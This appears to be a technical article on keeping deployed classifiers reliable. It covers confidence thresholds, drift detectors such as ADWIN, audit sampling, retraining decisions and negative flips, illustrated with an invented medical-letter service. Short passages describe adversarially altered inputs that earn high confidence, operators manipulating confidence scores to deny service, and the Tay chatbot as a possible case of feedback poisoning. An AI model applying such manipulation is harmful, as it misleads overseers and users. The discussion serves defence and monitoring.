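Results can be much worse on data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Every detector trained without labelled examples of unfamiliar materials had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Detectors trained with such examples scored close to 1 in several settings, so the information needed to identify unfamiliar materials was available in those settings, but the other detectors didn't use it.

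How well a detector catches unusual inputs also depends on what makes them unusual. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) examined stray marks on images. One detector had an AUROC of 0.84 when ink marks resembled the part of the image that the model relied on, but only 0.62 when they looked different. A person would probably expect the opposite, since a mark in an odd colour is easier to see.

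A detector for unfamiliar inputs can't replace the confidence score, because models also make errors on familiar inputs. In Gogulapati's test on ordinary photographs, the highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.92 for finding errors, compared with 0.82 for a simple measure of distance from the training data. Two confidence measures combined also had an AUROC of 0.92, which fell to 0.88 when the distance measure was added. The test used only one network, and its distance measure was deliberately basic, so a better measure might improve error detection.

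### Inputs altered on purpose

Distribution shift and unfamiliar inputs usually arise by accident, but an attacker can deliberately alter an input so that the model gives a wrong answer with a high confidence score. The changes can be too small for a person to notice.

Hein and colleagues tested such altered photographs on the same ten-class network. The altered photographs scored 1.00 on average, and practically all of them passed the threshold that accepted 95% of normal photographs. They nearly always scored higher than the normal ones, so the AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.03, far below chance. Raising the threshold would therefore have withheld the normal photographs first. With the network trained on noise, the average score fell to 0.63, but 59% of the altered photographs still passed.

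The organisation that runs a model can also manipulate its confidence scores. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that doing so can hide errors or deny people a service while the model's accuracy stays high. Ordinary accuracy tests would therefore not reveal it. For example, a lender could make its model look unsure about applicants it would rather not serve, then give that uncertainty as the reason for turning them away. The thesis proposes calibration audits, combined with a cryptographic proof that the organisation ran the model it claims to have run.

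### Groups for which the score works badly

A confidence threshold can lower the average error rate while raising it for some patients. Suppose a service labels medical letters, and 100 of the letters it receives one day describe giant cell arteritis in unusual words. It labels only 40 of these correctly. With a threshold of 0.95, it accepts 10 of the correct labels and 30 of the wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted labels falls from 40% to 25% for these patients, although it rises from 94% to 99% overall.

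Jones and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They studied five tasks in which a model can rely on a misleading clue. One task is detecting fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment.

In all five tasks, a stricter threshold raised average accuracy. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were mixed:

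- When models judged hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for this group fell as the threshold rose.
- On the X-rays and two other tasks, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- When models judged whether one sentence followed from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to half. In the next-lowest group it rose from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues prove that if a model is right on less than half of a group, and the scores of its right and wrong answers have similar, regular distributions, then every increase in the threshold lowers its accuracy on the group's remaining answers. This happens because wrong answers make up a growing share of the group's answers as the score rises. If the model is right on more than half of the group, a higher threshold can raise accuracy, but they also show that the accuracy gap between that group and others tends to widen if it was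 large to begin with.

One remedy is to train the model to reduce error in whichever group has the highest error, without changing the confidence threshold. In tests, withholding the model's low-confidence predictions then improved accuracy in every group. This training requires group labels on the training data, which many teams don't have.

Later papers examine whose outputs the product withholds. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models are often less certain about groups with few training examples, so members of those groups get fewer automatic answers. Whether that harms them depends on what the product does instead. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested uncertainty-based withholding on US income data. The share of high earners that the model wrongly classed as low earners differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women.

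Withholding is sometimes more even across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. With an overall target of 20%, the models withheld 19% to 22% of predictions for each gender. The spread was wider by age, from 15–18% for the younger year groups to 22–29% for the older ones. These results and those on income can both be right because they come from different models and data, so a team has to measure how often its own model withholds predictions for each group.

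An audit of accepted outputs has to measure each group's coverage, the share of cases the model answers, as well as its error rate. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) points out that a group's error rate can look low because the model withheld most of its answers. Broad categories can also hide problems in smaller groups within them, a weakness that *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) finds in most existing methods. But smaller groups provide fewer cases to check, which makes their error rates less certain. If nurses check 20 accepted letters from one group and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about 14%.

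### Agents that take many steps

An agent's task can fail because of a single wrong step. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a task are right is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong and errors are independent, about 39% of 50-step tasks would contain at least one error, even though a 1% error rate looks good for a single output. For 95% of these tasks to finish without an error, the rate per step would have to be about 0.1%.

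Errors in real tasks are rarely independent. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in 50-step tasks, up to 99% of the tasks could be free of errors when the errors all fall in the same few tasks, compared with 50% when no task contains more than one. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, because the agent builds on its own earlier results. But an agent that notices a mistake can sometimes correct it, so a wrong step doesn't always ruin the task.

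A stricter threshold for each step soon makes an agent impractical. If the product independently withheld 2% of steps, 64% of 50-step tasks would stop at least once to wait for a person. Shorter tasks have fewer errors and fewer stops. With a 1% error rate per step, about 90% of ten-step tasks contain no error, which is one argument for the ten-step limit that many of the teams surveyed by Pan and colleagues kept to.

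A confidence threshold can also miss harm caused by a series of correct outputs, because each score estimates only whether one output is right. Suppose an agent in the letter service moves appointments to make room for urgent patients. Each move follows the booking rules and scores 0.99, but the same routine patient gets moved back six times and waits a year. To catch this, the product needs a rule that covers the whole series, such as a limit on how often anyone's appointment can move.

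## Noticing that performance has dropped

Suppose several clinics start using a new printed form for the referrals they send to the invented letter service. The model misreads some of these referrals but scores them as highly as before. The service still accepts 7,000 letters a day, but it now labels 280 of them wrongly instead of 70, which raises the error rate among accepted letters from 1% to 4%. The nurses notice nothing unusual because they still read 3,000 withheld letters a day, and all 210 extra errors are in letters that never reach them.

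In any product where staff review only withheld outputs, errors in the accepted ones can go unnoticed. To find the drop, the team needs correct answers for some accepted letters, which can come from later outcomes, complaints or an audit sample. It can also look for changes in the inputs and scores, which are available immediately for every letter, but a drop like this one may not show up in them at all.

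### Answers that arrive late or never

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers, tool websites and other sources. Fifteen report that correct answers arrive late, never arrive, or disappear because someone acted on the output. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Eight offer a workaround for part of the problem.

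Late answers delay detection by the same amount. Oda (2026) measured this on artificial data in *What Changed?*. With immediate answers, Oda's monitor detected a change after 1,300 cases. This rose to 2,300 cases when the answers came 1,000 cases late, and to 3,300 when they came 2,000 cases late. In the letter service, the right answer might be a diagnosis made six weeks after the letter. By the time the first diagnosis for a letter on the new form arrived, about 8,800 extra wrong labels would have gone out.

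Complaints can arrive sooner, and Abdelkader and colleagues' survey found that user feedback was the most common way of discovering faults. If clinics reported one in 50 wrong labels on the day they received them, complaints would rise from about 1.4 to 5.6 a day, and staff would probably notice within days. But clinics won't report errors they don't recognise, and the number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so complaints can't replace a measured error rate.

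### Audit samples

Suppose nurses audit a random sample of 20 accepted letters a day, and the team raises an alarm if a batch of n letters contains at least k wrong labels. If the true error rate is b, the chance of an alarm is

1 − Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

The table uses the smallest k that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% per batch.

| Letters in a batch (invented figures) | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of detection at 4% | Days per batch | False alarms a year |
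|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 2.2% | 43% | 3 | 2.7 |
| 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 71% | 6 | 2.0 |
| 180 | 5 | 3.6% | 85% | 9 | 1.4 |

The nurses have to audit 120 to 180 letters to have a 71% to 85% chance of detecting the new form's effect in one batch. That takes six to nine days, during which about 1,300 to 1,900 extra wrong labels reach the clinics.

Smaller batches can reveal a problem sooner, because a change that one batch misses may show up in the next. If the change begins at the start of a batch, detection takes about 7 days on average with batches of 60 and 11 days with batches of 180. However, the smaller batches cause about twice as many false alarms.

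Twenty letters a day is probably too few to audit for this service. With the earlier costs of 3 for a review and 50 for an error, auditing 180 a day would cost 480 more a day. It would complete the largest batch in one day instead of nine, preventing about 1,680 errors and saving 84,000. The bigger audit pays for itself if a change like this happens at least once every 175 days.

As with withheld letters, the nurses should judge each letter before they see the model's label. If they overlooked half of the errors, an error rate of 4% would look like 2%, and the chance of detecting it in a batch of 120 with the same alarm rule would fall from 71% to 22%.

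### Changed inputs and changed answers

Researchers call distribution shift virtual drift when only the inputs change and real drift when the right answers change. A test that examines only inputs would raise an alarm for a new letterhead, even if the model labels the letters just as accurately as before. It would also miss a new guideline that makes a previously routine complaint urgent.

The printed form is also a case of virtual drift, because each patient is as urgent as before. It lowers accuracy only because the model reads the form badly. An alarm about the inputs doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen, so it is a reason to check the outputs.

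In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested both situations. They shuffled the cases in seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point. In one test they rearranged the input columns. In another they kept the inputs the same but changed the correct answer for every case of one class. They repeated each test 50 times per dataset.

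The table shows F1 scores for detecting sudden changes. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of changes that were detected, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | What it monitors | Rearranged inputs | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| SEED | The model's errors | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | The model's errors | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | The model's errors | 0.27 | 0.16 |

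The input detector was nearly perfect on one test and useless on the other. The detectors that monitor errors could find both changes, but unreliably, even though they received the right answer immediately after every prediction. Another error-based detector, GMA, caught nearly every change, but at least 92% of its alarms were false.

Input tests are still useful for choosing which letters to audit. Suppose 1,400 of the 7,000 accepted letters use the new form, and 224 of them (16%) are labelled wrongly. An input test could flag the form on its first day, and the nurses could spend that day's 20 audits on it. An alarm triggered by two errors would have an 85% chance of detecting the problem and less than a 2% chance of being false. Random audits would need nine days to reach the same chance of detection.

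### ADWIN step by step

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) is one of the best-known drift detectors. Bifet and Gavaldà published it in 2007, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026). It monitors a stream of numbers, often 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. A team that doesn't have the correct answers to check outputs against can give it confidence scores or an input measurement instead.

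1. Add each new number to a window of recent numbers.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their averages. Repeat this for many possible splits.
3. If the averages at any split differ by more than an allowed gap, raise an alarm and discard the older part.
4. If they don't, keep the whole window and let it grow.

The window is therefore long when nothing changes, which helps ADWIN find small differences, and short after a change. In the form that common software uses, the allowed gap is

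√(2vL / m) + 2L / (3m), with m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and L = ln(2 ln(n) / δ).

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is the size of the window, v is the variance of the numbers in it, and δ sets the detector's sensitivity. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

ADWIN is very slow to detect a change when few right answers are available. Suppose the window holds 2,000 audited letters with 1% wrong, and δ has the common default of 0.002. After the accepted error rate rises to 4%, the difference between the averages exceeds the allowed gap only after roughly 1,250 more audited letters, or about two months at 20 a day. The batch test is much faster because it assumes the team already knows the normal error rate, and because it tolerates a few false alarms a year.

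### How reliable drift detectors are

Oda compared several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 cases. Some streams changed halfway through and others never changed.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Changes missed | Cases until detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on one type of change | 56 to 5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21 to 660 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |
| D3 (inputs only) | 0% | Every change in the right answers | 1,000 |

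When Oda made Page–Hinkley strict enough to raise no false alarms on unchanged streams, it missed every change of the type that ADWIN had often missed. DDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. Oda's own monitor, which tests inputs and answers separately, raised no false alarms in 40 runs and missed no changes in 30, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%.

A detector's performance also depends on the model whose errors it monitors. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate rises well above its lowest level so far. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran it on one gradually changing stream with different models. With a simple probability model, it raised about one false alarm per 238,000 cases and missed 70% of the changes. With a decision tree, it raised about one per 1,400 cases and missed 40%.

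ADWIN was steadier in that comparison, with a false alarm every 4,400 to 9,700 cases and 20% to 40% of changes missed. If the letter service somehow had right answers for all of the 7,000 letters it accepts each day, that would mean roughly one false alarm a day. Cerqueira and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors stayed fairly similar across five models, but ADWIN's F1 score ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. A team therefore can't expect a detector's published false-alarm rate to hold in its own product.

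### Estimating accuracy without right answers

If a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, their average is an estimate of its accuracy. This estimate is often too high because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) add in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models are often overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so applying one correction to all classes can make the estimates for rare classes worse. Their method corrects each class separately, and it reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

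Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, counts low scores instead of averaging all of them:

1. Take labelled examples like the training data that the model did not train on, and measure its error rate on them.
2. Find the score t at which the share of examples scoring below t equals that error rate.
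3. Count the share of new, unlabelled inputs that score below t. This is the estimated error rate.

In the letter service, 600 of 10,000 labels are wrong, so t is set so that exactly 600 letters score below it, say at 0.72. If 900 of the next 10,000 letters score below 0.72, the estimated error rate is 9%. Those 900 letters need not be the mislabelled ones, because only the totals have to match. The cut-off t is separate from the threshold for accepting letters.

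Garg and colleagues compared ATC with the average score on many kinds of changed data. The table shows how far, on average, each method's estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. Both methods used temperature scaling first.

| New data | Average score | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| General photographs, collected differently | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same varieties as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
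| Living things, new varieties of the same classes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new varieties of the same classes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC did better in every row, but its errors were large when the new data contained varieties missing from the training data. Even an error of 4 points would hide the rise from 1% to 4% in the letter service.

ATC would also miss the printed form, because the form does not change the scores. Each day, 600 letters still score below 0.72, so the estimate stays at 6% while the true error rate over all letters has risen to 8.1%.

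Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this kind of failure in general. Without assumptions about what has changed, the same unlabelled inputs are compatible with different error rates. For example, suppose a model labels a letter "urgent" whenever it mentions a headache. Of 1,000 letters, 100 are urgent, and 80 of those mention a headache, as do 90 of the 900 routine letters. The model misses 20 urgent letters and wrongly flags 90 routine ones, so its error rate is 11%.

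The next month, 310 letters mention a headache, up from 170. If letters with and without a headache are each as likely to be urgent as before, the model now gets 18% wrong. If instead more patients are urgent, but urgent and routine letters each read as they did before, then 300 letters are urgent and the model gets 13% wrong. The letters fit both explanations, so only correct answers or outside knowledge can show which is true. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), estimation methods commonly assume that the correct answers for given inputs have not changed. That assumption fails when a new guideline changes which letters count as urgent.

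Some products have to rely on estimates of accuracy because privacy rules prevent staff from reading what users write. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, studied this problem for guardrails, which are filters that flag harmful requests to an AI service. They trained other models to predict whether a guardrail's decision was right, then tested them on datasets not used in training. Even the best-calibrated predictions differed from the true accuracy by about 20 points on average.

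The predictions were much better at ranking decisions. In one pairing, the highest-scoring fifth of decisions were right about 37 percentage points more often than the lowest-scoring fifth. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which decisions to check more closely, but not to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy.

### When the provider changes the model

A product that calls a language model through a provider's API can get worse even when its code and users have not changed, because the provider may have updated the model or its settings. A team can test for this by sending the model the same labelled examples every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Because the examples stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the model or from the way the product calls it.

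Suppose the letter service used such a model and replayed 500 letters each night. Randomness normally changes about five labels, but one morning 25 have changed. Twenty went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If a change in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this bad would happen about once in 500 times, so the update has almost certainly made the model worse on these letters.

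Researchers also probe live models repeatedly with prepared questions. Faulkner and colleagues point out that these probes measure performance only on those questions, which may be quite different from what users send. The nightly test has the same limit, so it would never reveal the new form. The test works best alongside an audit of fresh letters. If the audited error rate rises while the nightly results stay the same, the letters or the right answers have probably changed. If both get worse on the same day, the model is the more likely cause.

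If the provider allows it, the team can pin the product to a fixed version of the model and run this comparison before an update reaches users. If another model judges the outputs, the team has to test that model in the same way, using stored outputs whose correct verdicts are known. Otherwise an update to the judge could look like a change in the product's quality, or hide a real one.

### What reviews of monitoring find

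Many teams monitor what they can measure immediately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 studies, explains that changes in inputs and predictions are used as substitutes for accuracy because right answers are often unavailable. These changes were among the most frequently monitored properties in the 2026 review. Only two of its 94 sources monitored changes in the relationship between inputs and right answers, although sources that measure accuracy directly could also detect the effects of such changes.

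There is little evidence of how well monitoring works in daily use. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, and most of those are websites for monitoring tools. Another 24 report tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and nine report tests in a live product. A successful test on stored data is useful evidence about detection, but it can't show whether staff received the alarm in time or acted on it.

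Finding the cause of a drop in performance is often harder than detecting it. Thirty-one sources describe trouble tracing a fault to one part of a system, more than describe any other difficulty. A sudden rise in wrong labels might come from the model, a scanner that cuts off the bottom of each page, or a program that reads the form's fields in the wrong order. None of the 94 sources describes monitoring every part of a product, from the incoming data to the effect on users.

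The evidence is weakest for generative AI, which includes language models. Most sources on it make claims about use in real products without evaluating them. According to Naveed and colleagues, one company says more than 4,000 teams use its monitoring tool, but that number doesn't measure how many drops in performance the tool has caught or missed.

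## Deciding when to retrain, and releasing the new model

A drop in accuracy doesn't always justify retraining, which costs money, takes days or weeks and can introduce new errors. A retraining trigger is the rule for when to start. It can be based on a set date, an alarm from a drift detector, a measured fall in accuracy, or an estimate of what retraining would cost and save.

### Schedules, drift alarms and measured decline

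Retraining on a fixed schedule needs no monitoring, but the team pays for each retraining even if nothing has changed. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a schedule with two error-based triggers. One retrained the model when its error rate over the last 200 cases passed a limit, and the other when ADWIN detected a change in the error rate. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready.

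Halfway through each artificial stream of 10,000 cases, the right answers changed suddenly, changed gradually, or began to switch back and forth. The table shows accuracy after that point for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| Trigger | Sudden change | Gradual change | Switching back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error rate above a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
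| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining clearly performed best under sudden and gradual change, and it also performed best under those conditions on real records of network traffic and loans. The error limit's lead in the last column could be due to chance.

The error limit did badly because it used up its retrainings too early. When training was fast, it triggered 11.7 retrainings on average before the change and none after it. The limit was 27%, and the normal error rate was about 24%. In a window of 200 cases, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 3 points, so false triggers were almost certain. This is stronger evidence against setting the limit so close to the normal rate than against using measured accuracy to trigger retraining. ADWIN had the opposite problem, using only 30% of its allowed retrainings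 under gradual change.

Slow training can also disrupt a retraining schedule. In one case, retraining was due every 500 cases, but 520 cases arrived in the time it took to train and release a model. Every second retraining was therefore skipped, and only about ten of the 20 budgeted retrainings took place.

The choice of trigger hardly mattered when the model also learned a little from every new case. None of 54 comparisons under this condition showed a practically important difference, even with models that were never fully retrained. But Dasari used a simple linear model that received the right answer immediately after each prediction, whereas the invented letter service may wait six weeks for a diagnosis.

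Input drift alone is a weak reason to retrain. Dasari examined a set of card transactions in which 190 of 428 input measurements had clearly shifted, yet accuracy had not consistently fallen. A team that retrained whenever its inputs shifted would often do so unnecessarily.

The system in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, right answers are available for at least 70% of the planned training cases, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points. If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions isn't met, the system alerts staff instead. On one test stream, these rules cut the average number of retrainings before the real change from 17 to two. A 5-point requirement would be too strict for the letter service, where the accepted error rate rose by only 3 points.

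When the penalty for retraining was low, retraining on a schedule or at every alarm usually gave better results than the cautious system. On four of the 13 streams, the cautious system did better than retraining on a schedule, retraining at every alarm or never retraining, but only when the penalty was within a certain range. On one stream, the penalty for each retraining had to equal that of 237 to 961 wrong predictions.

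### Forecasting the cost

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the price of retraining into the decision. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of a wrong output and N the number of outputs in each period. The total cost over T periods is

C = eN × (αR + Σ p(t)), with α = c / (eN),

where R is the number of retrainings and p(t) is the error rate in period t of the most recently trained model. The ratio α compares the price of one retraining with the cost of getting every output in a period wrong.

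A team can't know future error rates, so the method forecasts them:

1. Measure how often each past model was wrong on data from its own period and later ones.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the model's training date, the period of use, the gap between them and measures of how far the data have shifted.
3. Turn each prediction into a range of likely values, using a Beta distribution.
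4. Add up the forecast costs for the remaining periods, once with retraining now and once without, assuming that the same rule makes the later decisions.
5. Compare the 95th percentiles of the two totals, and retrain if the total with retraining is lower.
6. Add the latest measured error rates and repeat in the next period.

Using the 95th percentile instead of the average favours the choice with the less damaging bad outcomes.

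Regol and colleagues tested the method on records from New South Wales, using a model that predicted whether the electricity price would rise or fall. They compared it with drift detectors and with CARA, an earlier method that weighs the cost of retraining against the estimated cost of keeping an old model. The perfect schedule in the table requires knowing all future error rates, so no real team could follow it. Costs are in units of eN.

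| Method | Retrainings, high price (α = 0.9) | Total cost, high price | Retrainings, low price (α = 0.1) | Total cost, low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.33 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN, strict | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| ADWIN, loose | 1.17 | 3.32 | 1.17 | 2.39 |
| Perfect schedule | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

At the high retraining price, it was best not to retrain at all. The forecasting method nearly always produced that schedule, while ADWIN, which ignores cost, retrained as often as it did at the low price. At the low price, the perfect schedule retrained between five and six times and reached 83% accuracy, while the forecasting method retrained less than half as often and reached 75%. The forecasting method was still the cheapest of the methods a team could use in practice, but its lead over the looser ADWIN setting was small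 compared with the variation between trials.

Over the full range of prices, the forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. CARA cost slightly less on the seventh, flight delays. The main experiments also relied on models and data from several earlier periods, which a new product lacks. And a forecast based on past patterns can't predict that clinics will introduce a new form.

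### When retraining pays for itself

The invented letter service can do a simpler calculation. The new form causes 210 extra accepted errors a day, which cost 10,500 a day at 50 each. If retraining costs 200,000 and fully restores accuracy, it pays for itself about 19 days after release. If it removes only half of the extra errors, it takes about 38 days.

The form also has to stay in use long enough for retraining to break even. If labelling, training and testing take two weeks, that happens about 33 days after the decision to start, so a service whose clinics plan to drop the form next month would do better with another remedy.

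An unnecessary retraining would waste 200,000, so the team should confirm an alarm before retraining. Nurses could check another 500 accepted letters at a cost of 1,500. They would expect to find about five errors if the error rate had not changed and about 20 if it had risen to 4%. Waiting for much more evidence is expensive, since each week of delay costs 73,500.

### Protecting patients until the new model is ready

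During two weeks of preparation, the new form would cause 2,940 extra wrong labels. Raising the confidence threshold would not help, because wrong labels on the new form no longer tend to have lower confidence scores than correct ones. It would also send the nurses more letters from clinics that never adopted the form.

Sending every letter on the new form to a nurse works better. The service accepts 1,400 of these letters a day and mislabels 224 of them, so the table includes 1,400 extra reviews a day. Its figures assume that the nurses have time for these reviews and make no mistakes.

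| What the service does (invented figures) | Wrong labels accepted per day | Letters reviewed per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 280 | 3,000 | 23,000 |
| Sends all letters on the new form to nurses | 56 | 4,400 | 16,000 |
| Switches the model off | 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Uses a retrained model with its accuracy restored | 70 | 3,000 | 12,500 |

Switching the model off is the most disruptive option, but it would be the right one if the team couldn't tell which letters were affected and the error rate kept rising. Rolling back to an earlier model would be easy, but no earlier model was trained on the form.

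Reviewing the affected letters also makes retraining less urgent. With the review in place, a new model saves 3,500 a day instead of 10,500, so it takes 57 days to pay for itself. Teams that skip this comparison can rush out a model when a few extra nurses would have given them time to test it.

### Labels for the new model

The extra reviews have another benefit. They produce 1,400 labelled examples of the new form each day, which the team can use for training.

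Without checked labels, the service could easily train on its own mistakes. When the model labels a letter "routine" and nobody checks it, the database records a routine referral. If developers later treat such records as correct, 16% of their examples on the new form are wrong, and the new model learns to repeat the errors. A test on the same records would then count the repeated errors as correct.

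Retraining on only the withheld letters avoids the false labels but leaves out the letters the model got wrong with high confidence. The team therefore needs to record who or what supplied each label and have nurses also label a random sample of accepted letters. A lender never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it would have to approve some borderline applicants to find out.

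Training only on recent cases can make a model less accurate. In Dasari's loan data, models that learned from every new case were slightly less accurate with scheduled full retrainings (70.2%) than without them (71.5%). Each retraining used a small set of recent loans, so the model briefly lost what it had learned from older ones. The letter service should mix examples of the new form with older letters, since most clinics still use the old layout.

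Before retraining, the team also has to find out whether the world has really changed or the data are faulty. If a scanner cuts off the bottom of each page, a model trained on those pages learns to work around a fault that an engineer may soon fix. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* describes automatic checks for missing values, readings stuck at one number and sudden shifts in an input's average. In tests, the checks flagged 99.9% of obviously corrupted cases but only 0.5% of cases corrupted in a way designed to evade them. A person should also look at some of the raw letters.

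People can also corrupt training data deliberately. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Within 16 hours it had posted racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down, blaming a coordinated attack.

There is little public evidence that users retrained Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist, though accounts of it often say so. Some of its worst posts repeated what users had told it to repeat, but others did not, such as its answer that the Holocaust was made up. PCWorld reported that Microsoft had not explained how the attack worked, and that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases it repeated. Nobody has publicly established whether repeating was a built-in command or learned behaviour. Tay is a good warning against exposing a bot to hostile users without adequate filters, but it is weaker evidence about how bad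 feedback changes a model.

A product that learns from feedback can limit how much any one account contributes and hold new examples for checking before training on them. Both measures slow learning, which is a reason not to update a sensitive product after every case, even though updating that often worked well in Dasari's experiments.

### New errors on cases the old model got right

Even a more accurate model usually gets some cases wrong that the old model got right. Researchers call these errors negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used the term for image classifiers. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong.

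Suppose the letter service tests two possible new models on 10,000 letters with known answers. The old model gets 600 wrong, and each new one gets 500 wrong.

| New model (invented figures) | Old errors fixed | New errors | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 50 | 0.5% |
| B | 400 | 300 | 3.2% |

Both are 95% accurate, but B causes six times as many new errors. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes two updates that change accuracy equally but introduce different numbers of new errors. New errors can do extra harm because people and software have adapted to the old ones. A nurse may know that the old model was unreliable on eye complaints and check those letters carefully, but have no reason to suspect the labels on letters about headaches.

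Adding a class makes negative flips especially likely, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). If the service added "soon" between "urgent" and "routine", the new model could mislabel as "soon" some letters that the old model labelled correctly. The paper adds that flips can occur even in cases with high confidence scores, which a threshold would let through.

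To judge whether a new model is better overall, a team needs only the letters on which exactly one of the two models is right. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* uses a standard test for this:

z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken).

The z value is about 7.1 for A and 3.8 for B, so both are almost certainly more accurate than the old model. The paper's rule is to release a model if z is at least 1, a low threshold that a model no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

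The test treats all errors equally, so nurses should also read the broken cases. At the earlier costs of 200 for an urgent letter marked routine and 10 for the reverse, one new urgent letter marked routine cancels the benefit of fixing 20 routine letters marked urgent. The team should also compare the models separately on old letters and on the new form, since a large gain on one can hide a loss on the other. It also needs an absolute standard, because a new model with an accepted error rate of 3.5% beats the current 4% but is still far from the 1% the hospital board expects.

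Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right. Predicting flips after training is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals available when language models answer and found none that reliably identified the new errors across updates. Developers can't count on the new model's confidence to reveal these errors, so the old model's answers are worth keeping.

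### When the old threshold means something else

A retrained model can rank outputs better than the old one and still return higher or lower scores overall. Suppose the letter service's new model makes 500 errors a day instead of 600 but is more confident. It scores 8,500 letters at or above the old threshold of 0.95, and 200 of those labels are wrong. If the team kept that threshold, the service would send out 200 wrong labels a day instead of the usual 70. If the team raised it to 0.98, the service might accept 7,200 letters with 60 wrong.

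Companies that sell scores to other businesses have met this problem too. Sift, a fraud-detection company, scores online transactions from 0 to 100, and a customer might block everything above 95. Dadok (2018), in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, explains how the company checks each new model before release. It runs the old and new models on separate samples of a customer's traffic and calculates

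change = (new share above the threshold − old share) / old share.

The relative change matters because it determines how much analysts' workload grows. If a review queue grows from 20% to 21% of traffic, analysts have 5% more to read, but if it grows from 0.5% to 1.5%, they have three times as much. Sift calculates the change at every whole-number threshold, with a margin for sampling error. Where the change is too large, Sift converts the new scores to the old scale or recommends a new threshold to the customer.

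In 2026, Cisco released software that converts each raw score from an attack detector into a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a threshold at that score would block. The company fits a new conversion function for each new detector, so a customer who chose to block one harmless request in 1,000 keeps that rate after the update.

Estimating a low rate takes a lot of data. Cisco's rule of thumb is that estimating a rate p to within about half its value takes 16/p harmless examples. A rate of one in 1,000 needs 16,000 examples, and one in 10,000 needs 160,000. The conversion also holds only while harmless traffic stays similar.

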